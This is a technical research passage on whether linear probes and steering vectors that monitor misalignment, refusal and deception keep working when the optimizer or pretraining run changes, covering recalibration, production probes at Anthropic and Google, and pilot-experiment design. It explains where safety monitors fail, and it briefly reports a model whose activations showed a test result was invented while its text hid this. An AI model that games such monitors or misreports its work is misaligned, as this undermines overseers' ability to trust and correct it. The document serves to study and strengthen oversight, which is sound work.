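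### Linear directions for misalignment

Misalignment is one of the few safety concepts that researchers have tested directly, and several studies have found that it is linearly readable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA, each on a different harmful dataset. Linear probes trained to tell each model's harmful answers from its harmless ones reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95, depending on the model and layer. Probes trained on one model also beat chance on each of the other five. Among the three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, the difference-of-means directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.81.

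The direction seems to exist before harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt could read it in the base model with an AUROC of about 0.89. Nadaf found that four unrelated topics largely shared a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training.

Interventions suggest that these directions help cause the behaviour. Removing the persona direction from the activations of the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

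In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced some of the effect to particular attention heads in three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in every copy. In the model trained on financial advice, replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%, though they tested this on only nine prompts.

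One direction may not cover every kind of harmful training. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that the directions in models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found similar values when the datasets shared a conversational format, but an average of −0.04 between the directions from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. It also found that results could depend on details such as the length of the training responses.

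High cosine similarities can also exaggerate how much two models share. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of 0.57 between their models' directions for financial and sports advice. It fell to 0.04 after they rescaled the activations to give every direction equal variance, because most of the apparent agreement came from a few high-variance directions.

### Could a probe still read the direction after a spread-out update?

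A spread-out update might leave the persona direction weaker, harder to read or absent, and these are different outcomes. Suppose, for example, that harmful and harmless answers differ by a distance of 3 in a model's activations, and that the standard deviation within each class is 1 in every direction. A concentrated update puts the whole difference on the persona direction. A spread-out update uses 32 perpendicular directions, including the persona direction. The activations may shift along all 32 at once, by 3/√32 (about 0.53) on each, or they may shift by 3 along a single direction that is different for each of 32 equally common kinds of answer.

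| Where the difference lies | AUROC of a probe on the persona direction | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persona direction only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 32 directions that shift together | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 32 directions, one for each kind of answer | 0.52 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the old probe misses most of the signal, but a refitted probe recovers all of it by adding up the small shifts. Misalignment becomes harder to read with any single linear probe only in the third row. Linear readability therefore depends on whether the directions shift together across contexts, which the adapter's singular values do not measure.

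The published results contain signs of both patterns. Weckauff and colleagues' probes worked across models, which suggests a shared component. But Li and colleagues found that models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the harmful training data (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). This suggests that the change differs between contexts, as in the third row.

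The persona direction is more likely to become less active than to disappear, because it is readable before harmful fine-tuning and an adapter would have to erase it. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the average shift towards the persona shrank as the adapter's rank rose. A monitor that looks for this shift would give a lower reading on the higher-rank models, and that reading would be accurate because those models misbehaved less. Muon might have the same effect, but this is an inference from a comparison of adapter ranks, not optimizers.

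Models fine-tuned with Muon had a low misalignment rate, but the direction could still be more active in them than before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The change in this feature's activation separated all the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was harmful, although the models' measured misalignment was still zero.

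A flat spectrum also does not force the activations to shift in many directions. If most of a layer's inputs point roughly the same way, an adapter with equal singular values still sends them towards one output direction. Weights and activations can correspond only loosely. In another of Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona directions from the weight gradients left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%, even though removing them from the activations had prevented it.

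To settle the question, researchers could fine-tune one model on the same harmful data with Muon, Adam and Lion, and compare checkpoints with equal training loss. Each version would read the same harmful and harmless answers, written by another model. Using each model's own answers could fail, since one of Drake and Eberstadt's training runs produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction. The researchers would then compare the AUROC of the original persona direction, a refitted probe and separate probes for each topic:

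- If the original direction works equally well in every version, the optimizer has not made the concept harder to read. The average activation along that direction on ordinary questions would show whether the persona is less active.
- If only a refitted probe works, the readable signal has moved or spread out.
- If only the separate probes work, it has split between contexts.
- If every probe falls to chance, the concept is no longer linearly readable at that layer.

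## Moving probes and steering vectors to the new model

A probe trained on one model will almost certainly fail on another model pretrained from scratch, even if the two differ only in their random seed. An old probe's failure is therefore not evidence that a new optimizer has made the concept less linearly readable. Developers can reuse the labelled data and the procedure for fitting a probe or steering vector. They have to set the alarm threshold and steering strength again, because the old values depend on the old model's scale.

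| Part of the tool | Fine-tuned version of the same model | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights or steering vector | Often still work, with some loss | Fail unless someone fits a map between the models |
| Labelled texts and fitting procedure | Reusable | Reusable, apart from labels that record the model's own behaviour |
| Alarm threshold | Needs checking | Needs setting again |
| Steering strength | Needs checking | Needs setting again |

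### Why a new seed is enough to break a probe

Training starts from random weights. All coordinates of the residual stream are interchangeable at first, and positive and negative values are equally likely. Suppose a run with a two-dimensional residual stream ends with a harm direction of (0.8, 0.6). If we swap the two coordinates everywhere in the initial weights and train again on the same data, the run ends with (0.6, 0.8). If we instead flip the sign of the first coordinate, it ends with (−0.8, 0.6). The model's outputs are the same in all three cases, and the three sets of initial weights were equally likely.

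The argument holds for SGD, AdamW and Muon, because swapping coordinates or flipping signs in a gradient makes the same change to each optimizer's step. It also holds with weight decay and with the normalization layers that most current language models use.

In two dimensions, there are eight such versions of the harm direction, and their average cosine with the original is zero. In d dimensions, the typical cosine between the directions from two independent runs is 1/√d, which is about 0.012 for Kimi K2, where d is 7,168. If a refitted probe had a d′ of 2 and the noise were equal in every direction, the old probe would have a d′ of about 0.02 and an AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5. Half the time, it would rank harmless requests slightly above harmful ones.

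Fine-tuning starts from trained weights instead of new random ones, so the symmetry no longer applies. This explains why base-model probes still worked on distilled and instruction-tuned versions, and why Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early vectors could steer the finished chat model. Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning is therefore much less likely to break an old probe than pretraining again with the old optimizer.

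### Fitting a map between two models

Independently trained models can arrange concepts in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the arrangements in language and vision models are approximately the same up to a rotation. It tests this by fitting a rotation on some of the concepts that two models share, then using that rotation to map steering vectors for other concepts from one model to the other.

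A more flexible approach is to run models A and B on the same ordinary texts and fit a linear map between their activations:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Let h_B ≈ M h_A + b map the old model's activations to the new model's. A steering vector δ is a difference between two activations, so the offset b cancels and the vector becomes Mδ in the new model. A probe w scores the old model's activations as w·h_A, so using it on the new model requires a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the score gives (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the probe becomes Nᵀw in the new model.

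For example, suppose B holds the same two coordinates as A but stretches the first by a factor of 4. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.25, 1), so the two are now about 62 degrees apart. For a point (x, y) in A, moving the probe with the steering formula would give the score 16x + y instead of x + y. The two formulas give the same direction only if the map is a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale.

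Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, then used the maps to move probes and difference-of-means directions between every pair of models. The table compares the results with those of the receiving model's own probe and steering vector.

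| Concept | Above-chance AUROC that carried probes kept | Effect that carried steering vectors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| Whether the model can answer a question | 89–96% | 30–79% |

A monitor using a carried probe would miss more positive examples than you would expect from the AUROC figures. The carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79% of the separation, measured in d′. If the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, that probe catches 63% of the positive examples at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same rate, a carried probe with 65–79% of its d′ catches only 28–41%.

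For truthfulness and sentiment, steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair. But 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. Some of the loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts used to test the concepts.

Other studies have moved directions between different sizes of the same model:

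- *Safety interventions.* *PRISM* (2026) moves them from a small tool-calling model to a larger one. It fits the map on harmless requests only, so the map itself needs no harmful examples.
- *Response language.* *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) carried vectors that change the language of a reply from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B version. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so a good average can hide complete failures.
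- *Maps from token vectors.* *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map on the rows of the two prediction heads instead of on activations. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 steered the 8B version, in most cases with a similar pattern of effects. The method depends on the two sets of token vectors having similar geometry.

The formulas in these studies give different steering vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the map's offset to the transferred steering vector, but Sadeghi and Becker leave it out. Since the offset is the same for every concept, adding it pushes the activations in a direction unrelated to the concept.

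None of these comparisons isolated the optimizer. Two models with the same architecture and data but different optimizers should be at least as similar as Llama and Gemma, so a map between them would probably work at least as well. This is an inference about concepts in general rather than harm or refusal in particular.

### Refitting with the old data

A developer that still has the labelled texts has little reason to rely on a map between the models, because probes moved that way did worse than probes trained on the new model. The labels are still valid for the new model, since a text such as the question about picking a neighbour's lock is equally harmful whichever model processes it.

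Labels that record a model's own behavior may not carry over to a new model. Sadeghi and Becker sampled six answers to each factual question and labelled it unknown if none was correct. The labels for the three models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65. Refusal labels also depend on the model. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) sorts political prompts by whether the model being steered refuses them. It uses a second model as the judge because Qwen3-Next-80B sometimes avoids a question with a government-aligned answer instead of an explicit refusal. A new model may refuse different prompts or refuse in different ways, so a developer would have to collect and judge its answers.

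Some settings in the fitting procedure also depend on the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha computed refusal directions for three chat models from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The best direction came from the last token at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth token from the end at layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B, and the eighth from the end at layer 20 in Qwen3 8B. Reusing an old model's layer and position on a new model could therefore make a good refusal direction look weak.

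The constant that covariance-aware probes add to the diagonal needs rescaling too. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Adding 1 to the diagonal would therefore far exceed the typical variance in Llama, leaving a probe close to the difference of means, but would barely change the typical variance in Gemma. The best constant for probing truthfulness or sentiment was between 1 and 3 times the average variance in all three models, so that ratio is a better starting point for a new model than the raw constant.

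Steering vectors need to be refitted separately from probes. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked best with a much larger constant, 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction closer to the difference of means. When both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness probe affected answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering with hallucination probes did not correct the answers of any of the seven models tested.

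### Setting the threshold and strength again

Developers can keep the same rule for choosing a probe's threshold even though the threshold itself changes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared classifiers by setting each one's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. Suppose an old probe's scores on those conversations are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at 3.09. If the standard deviation rises to 1.3 on a new model, the old threshold flags 0.9% of the conversations instead of 0.1%. The same rule would give a new threshold of 4.02.

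The desired rate can also change. Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests. That choice concerned the classifiers in general, but it shows that a threshold depends on policy as well as on the geometry of the activations.

Making steering strength proportional to the length of the activation vector was not enough to let Sadeghi and Becker use the same setting for every model. They added a‖h‖w, where h is the activation vector and w has length 1, but still used a reference strength of a = 0.1 for Llama and Qwen and 0.01 for Gemma, whose activations are far longer. One possible reason is that much of a vector's length can come from a few outlier coordinates that have little to do with the concept.

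They therefore compared directions at an equal side effect:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T) over neutral sentences

Here p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A developer moving a steering tool to a new model could raise the strength until K reaches the value accepted on the old model, then check whether the effect on refusal is large enough. Even when K on neutral sentences is the same for both models, steering may damage other tasks, such as coding, more in one model than in the other.

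García-Ferrero and colleagues instead estimate the scale from validation prompts. They project each prompt's activation onto the steering direction and divide the 95th percentile of the projections by the 95th percentile of the refusal scores. If these are 40 and 0.8, the scale is 50, and it falls to 25 if a new model's projections are half as large. They then pick the configuration that reduces refusals by the required amount while changing the probabilities of ordinary answers the least.

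### Released models as a natural experiment

Kimi K2 and the GLM models were trained at large scale with Muon, so researchers could look for safety directions in them. Meta trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 with AdamW, so results from those models could be used for comparison. But the main studies of transfer and refusal steering used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models instead. García-Ferrero and colleagues name Kimi among the strongest open-weight Chinese models, but their steering results come from Qwen3-Next-80B and a 4-billion-parameter model. They removed Qwen3-Next-80B's refusals on political topics while it kept refusing harmful requests.

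If a refitted refusal direction worked in the same test on Kimi K2, that one model would be enough to show that Muon does not rule out such directions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the chat training, the choice of layer or the refusal labels could have caused it.

Released models are much less useful for measuring whether Muon makes steering stronger or weaker, because they differ in more than the optimizer. Kimi K2 has over a hundred times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. Even DeepSeek changed the size, attention design and training data as well as the optimizer between DeepSeek-V3, which it trained with AdamW, and DeepSeek-V4. Chat training also differs between developers and versions.

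Sadeghi and Becker's results indicate roughly how much models vary for such reasons. They steered all three models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the abstention rate rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, a standard deviation of 13 points. If models within each optimizer group varied that much, a comparison of three Muon models with three AdamW models would have a standard error of about 11 points. A gap of 20 points between the groups could easily be due to chance, and a larger one could still come from differences in data or size.

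Unusually large or small activations in Kimi K2 would not show what effect Muon had either, because activation variance differs by a factor of several hundred thousand between Llama and Gemma.

### What makes a steering vector reliable

A steering vector can work on average but have no effect or the opposite effect on many individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for causes in the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

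Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences it was computed from. If two pairs of examples differ by (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average difference is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.98. If they differ by (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but the agreement is only 0.45. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it misses most of what separates each pair.

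The other measure is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector, which is the d′ of a difference-of-means probe.

The choice of optimizer could plausibly change both agreement and separation. In the earlier example with kings and queens, the sign update moved the singular and plural pairs in directions 45 degrees apart. A steering vector that averaged those two differences would have an agreement of 0.92, compared with 1 under SGD or Muon. Separation depends on within-class scatter, which probably differed between Fu and colleagues' Muon and AdamW models. Neither result concerns refusal or deception, and Braun did not compare optimizers. But both measures require only the examples used to compute the vector, so a developer can calculate them on the old and new models before running any steering tests.

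A change in the vector's direction is a weaker warning sign. Braun also computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall.

### The circuits behind refusal steering

Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector changes a model's answers. They treated the model as a network of connections between its attention and feed-forward components, then steered it while holding some connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the model's predictions.

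Within attention, refusal steering acts mainly through the value and output matrices, which carry content between tokens. Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered values, so that steering could not change which tokens the heads attend to. Performance fell by only 8.83% across the three models.

Given this result, MuonClip's cap on attention logits may have little direct effect on refusal steering, because it shrinks only the query and key weights. The value and output matrices are more likely to cause trouble, because they and the feed-forward matrices provided most of Muon's benefit in Wang and colleagues' experiments on rare facts. Muon could change how the value and output matrices pass on a refusal signal, though those experiments give no reason to expect the signal to weaken.

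The same reasoning is mildly reassuring about weight decay, because strong decay mainly reduced the rank of the query-key product in Han and colleagues' models. These links are inferences, since Cheng and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary the training recipe.

The same study also compared difference-of-means vectors with steering vectors trained in two ways. Within a model, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector also kept most of its effect when restricted to another vector's circuit. Different directions can therefore trigger the same mechanism, so a comparison between an AdamW model and a Muon model should measure the effect on refusals as well as the angles between vectors.

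How much pruning a steering vector tolerates may depend more on the optimizer. Cheng and colleagues set 85–96% of a refusal vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect, which is possible only if relatively few coordinates produce most of that effect. Since AdamW scales coordinates separately and Muon does not, a vector from a model trained with Muon might tolerate less pruning, though no one appears to have tested this.

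### Probes at frontier labs

Anthropic and Google both describe probes that run on live traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the system's decisions did not affect users, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system requires about 1% extra computation.

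The team's earlier experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that Anthropic fitted a new probe for the new model. The training data was easier to reuse. For the Sonnet 4 probe, the team took exchanges it had assembled for separate text classifiers and replaced the labels with scores from another classifier. The work followed 2025 research in which Anthropic tested linear probes as a lower-compute alternative to separate safety classifiers.

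Google has deployed probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train these probes on the deployed model's activations and choose the threshold on validation data. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so the team designed versions that pick out the highest-scoring parts of a prompt instead of averaging over all of it. They also trained probes from many random starting points and chose among them using validation results. A new Gemini model with different typical inputs could therefore need a different probe design even if its optimizer had not changed.

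Neither paper's description of its deployed probes includes a general rule for when to refit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also gives no such rule in its description of cybersecurity safeguards, in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier.

OpenAI also screens requests in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage as a fast topic classifier and do not say that it reads the main model's activations.

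Anthropic also examines activations before release. Its card for Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. Investigators used it to look for cases where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote, such as when its activations indicated that a test result was invented but its text did not say so. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the findings apply to the released version only to the extent that later training preserved the relevant representations. Anthropic also used emotion probes in assessing the welfare of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

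Steering vectors have come close to deployment as a safeguard. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models through methods such as changed prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It then dropped the plan and chose to visibly pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This safeguard does not require calibrating a steering strength for each new model.

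## Running the test before relying on the tools

A developer can learn much about how a new training recipe affects probes and steering vectors before starting the main training run. The developer first tests small pilot models that differ only in the recipe, then runs a few checks on the full model. This requires combining methods that researchers devised separately for comparing optimizers, checking probes and measuring steering.

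### Train pilots in matched pairs

The developer should train the pilot models in pairs, one with the old recipe and one with the new, using the same architecture, initial weights and order of training data for both. Each pair should use a new random seed, which changes the initial weights and the data order. A seed that raises the probe score under one recipe tends to raise it under the other, so part of the seed's effect cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

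With a fixed budget, more seeds mean smaller pilots. Larger pilots resemble the full model more closely, but a single pair is not enough to separate the recipe's effect from chance. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a change in training on 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain. The 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the paired differences with three pairs, and about 1.2 times with five. A difference that keeps changing sign from pair to pair is probably no larger than seed variation.

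The developer can first change the optimizer, weight decay and schedule together, which takes fewer runs and tests the recipe that the full model will use. Changing them one at a time shows which component caused a gap, so it is worth the extra runs only after a gap has appeared.

### Tune each optimizer separately

Reusing the old learning rate and weight decay saves compute but can handicap the new optimizer. Research papers often make the opposite mistake by comparing a carefully tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. The best settings also differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

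A fairer approach is to give both optimizers the same number of tuning runs. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings for each on small language and vision models, then trained the best ones with five matched seeds. They also calculated how much worse the result would have been, on average, with fewer settings. With one random setting, the loss averaged over training was 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, it was less than 1% above the best for both.

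The number of runs needed depends on how many settings matter. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the expected error from random search shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of runs and γ the effective number of settings. Halving the error takes twice as many runs when γ is 2 and four times as many when γ is 4.

The developer should choose the settings by validation loss, as for the full model, and fix them before fitting any probes. Choosing them by probe score could produce pilots unlike any model the developer would release. It is a sign of poor tuning if the best learning rate is at the edge of the range tested, or if changing a single setting still clearly lowers the loss.

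### Compare at matched compute and at matched loss

Comparing the optimizers at matched compute shows what to expect from the model the developer would train, and comparing them at matched loss helps explain the result. If probes work better on the Muon-trained model at equal compute but not at equal loss, Muon probably helped by reaching a lower loss with the same compute. If they still work better at equal loss, the two models probably represent the concept differently.

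"Equal compute" needs a definition. On Akhtar and colleagues' language models, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same amount of data, but AdamW did 3–7% better over the same training time. Their implementation of Muon spent more than half its training time on optimizer steps. Large developers have faster implementations, so a pilot should use the compute each optimizer is expected to need at full scale, rather than the time measured on one small machine.

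To match the loss, the developer could take an earlier checkpoint from the run with the lower loss. This requires no extra training, but it compares a model whose learning rate is still high with one whose rate has already fallen. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip while the learning rate decays, and they recommend comparing only final checkpoints. It would be better to do a shorter run with the faster optimizer and let it complete its own schedule. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, this takes less compute because several short decay phases can branch off one long run. The model from the shorter run will still have seen less text, so it will have had fewer chances to learn rare concepts.

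Plotting probe error against loss for all the finished runs shows whether the optimizers follow the same curve. *Nexus* (2026) plotted downstream-task loss this way and found no benefit from Muon beyond what its lower pretraining loss explained. That result may not extend to probes. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, and Jha and Reagen found different effective ranks at similar perplexity.

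### Refit the probes and run the controls

The developer should fit a new probe at every layer of every pilot. Reusing the old layer takes less compute, but the best layer may change. Reporting the best score from many layers can make a concept look more readable than it is, because one layer may score well by luck. The developer should therefore choose the layer on validation prompts and report its score on separate test prompts.

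All the probes need the same training prompts and labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions used to build the training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes worked. Using different instructions for the new recipe could easily hide the optimizer's effect or create a false one.

A shuffled-label control trains the same kind of probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced a version of it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. When the data consist of whole requests, all rewordings of a request should likewise share one random label. A control AUROC well above 0.5 on the test prompts then suggests that rewordings of the same request ended up in both the training and test sets. Results vary with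 the random labels, so the control needs several repetitions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles over three model seeds.

Every pilot needs its own control run because *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. Selectivity is a useful summary of the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) defines it as the probe's AUROC minus the control's.

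Detecting a probe that relies on surface wording requires a classifier trained on the text alone. Shuffled labels can't detect this because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used four simple inputs for its text classifiers: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The text classifier should have the same labelled examples as the probe, since its accuracy depends on them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier for toxicity scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labels but 0.836 with 500. For sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" matter, activations scored 0.97 and word counts 0.83.

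*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a probe can mislead badly without this control. The probes for harmful requests were at least 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases often exceeded 95%. The researchers then made the requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions.

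A probe of this kind could make any two training recipes look equally good, because both models receive the same words. Equal probe scores for two optimizers are therefore reassuring only if the probes clearly beat the text classifier.

### Set the threshold and test on shifted data

A monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall, which is the share of harmful cases it catches. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false reports by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the false reports at a false-positive rate of 1% and 56.8% at 2%. The test included only 37 false reports, so the 95% interval around 18.9% runs from about 9% to 34%. The developer should therefore compare recipes by recall at the false-positive rate the monitor will use, with enough harmful and harmless examples to measure both rates.

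To measure a rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a false-positive rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500 benign examples. With 1,000 examples, the margin would be 0.6 points. A rate of 0.1% with a margin of 0.02 points takes about 96,000 benign examples. Measuring recall takes fewer examples because the acceptable margin is wider. About 370 harmful requests are enough to measure a recall of 60% to within 5 points. The developer needs one set of benign examples to choose the threshold and another to check it.

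An old threshold can fail even when the probe's ranking of prompts barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public models, such as from a base model to its chat version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, it fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in their 18 main tests. Choosing a new threshold from stored benign prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine base-model tests, without new labels. None of these updates isolated the effect of the optimizer.

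Next, the developer should run the same probe and threshold on kinds of text absent from the probe's training data. Useful sets include harmful requests from other sources, paraphrases, long documents, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 43% of the harmful requests in datasets the probes had not been trained on. In Kramár and colleagues' tests for Gemini, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those hidden in long prompts. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it would have cost 22 times as much.

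### Test steering for effect and side effects

Steering vectors have to be scaled to the size of the new model's activations, which varies widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average activation lengths of 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. Activations also tend to grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), so a steering strength chosen on a smaller pilot model may be too weak for the full model. The optimizer could matter too, since weights trained with Muon were 2.2 times as large as those trained with AdamW in one setup in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026).

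The simplest adjustment keeps the vector's length in proportion to the average activation:

relative strength = length of the added vector / average length of the activations

A vector of length 8 added to activations of length 40 has a relative strength of 0.2. If the new model's activations have a length of 100, the same relative strength requires a vector of length 20. Keeping the old length would reduce the relative strength to 0.08, and the developer might wrongly conclude that steering no longer works. Making the vector too long relative to the activations produces incoherent text. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations were 2.5 times as long at a late layer as two layers earlier, and coherence collapsed when the researchers used the same range of strengths.

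Another option is to scale the vector by the distance between the class averages. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) did this because activation lengths were about seven times as large as the differences between emotional and neutral examples. A strength set relative to this distance is easier to reuse across models, but it is only a starting point, and the developer should also test weaker and stronger values.

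To choose a steering setting, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first picks the layer where steering changes the target behaviour most, then the strength that changes it most without lowering scores on three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. Raj then fixes the setting and uses new questions to test both the change in behaviour and the drop in benchmark scores. Across four chat models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed with a limit of 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points.

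Testing whether steering keeps accuracy loss within a small limit takes many questions. If steering changes whether the model answers correctly on 5% of 1,500 questions, the margin of error on the average change in accuracy is about 1.1 points, so even a harmless vector could fail a 1-point limit.

A random vector of the same length and a vector computed from shuffled labels should both have much less effect than the real vector. If they work as well, the effect comes from disturbing the model in general rather than from a refusal direction. Some of Raj's approved settings still harmed abilities outside the protected benchmarks, so the developer should also test tasks not used to choose the strength and harmless requests that the model should still answer.

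### Where pilot results may fail to scale

In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments on small models alone cannot show that a result will hold for larger ones, so someone has to check it at a larger scale. They add that small models cannot be used to study abilities that appear only above a certain size. A pilot model too weak to plan a deception is a poor test of a deception probe, though it may work well for harmful topics. For refusal, both pilots in a pair also need the same safety training.

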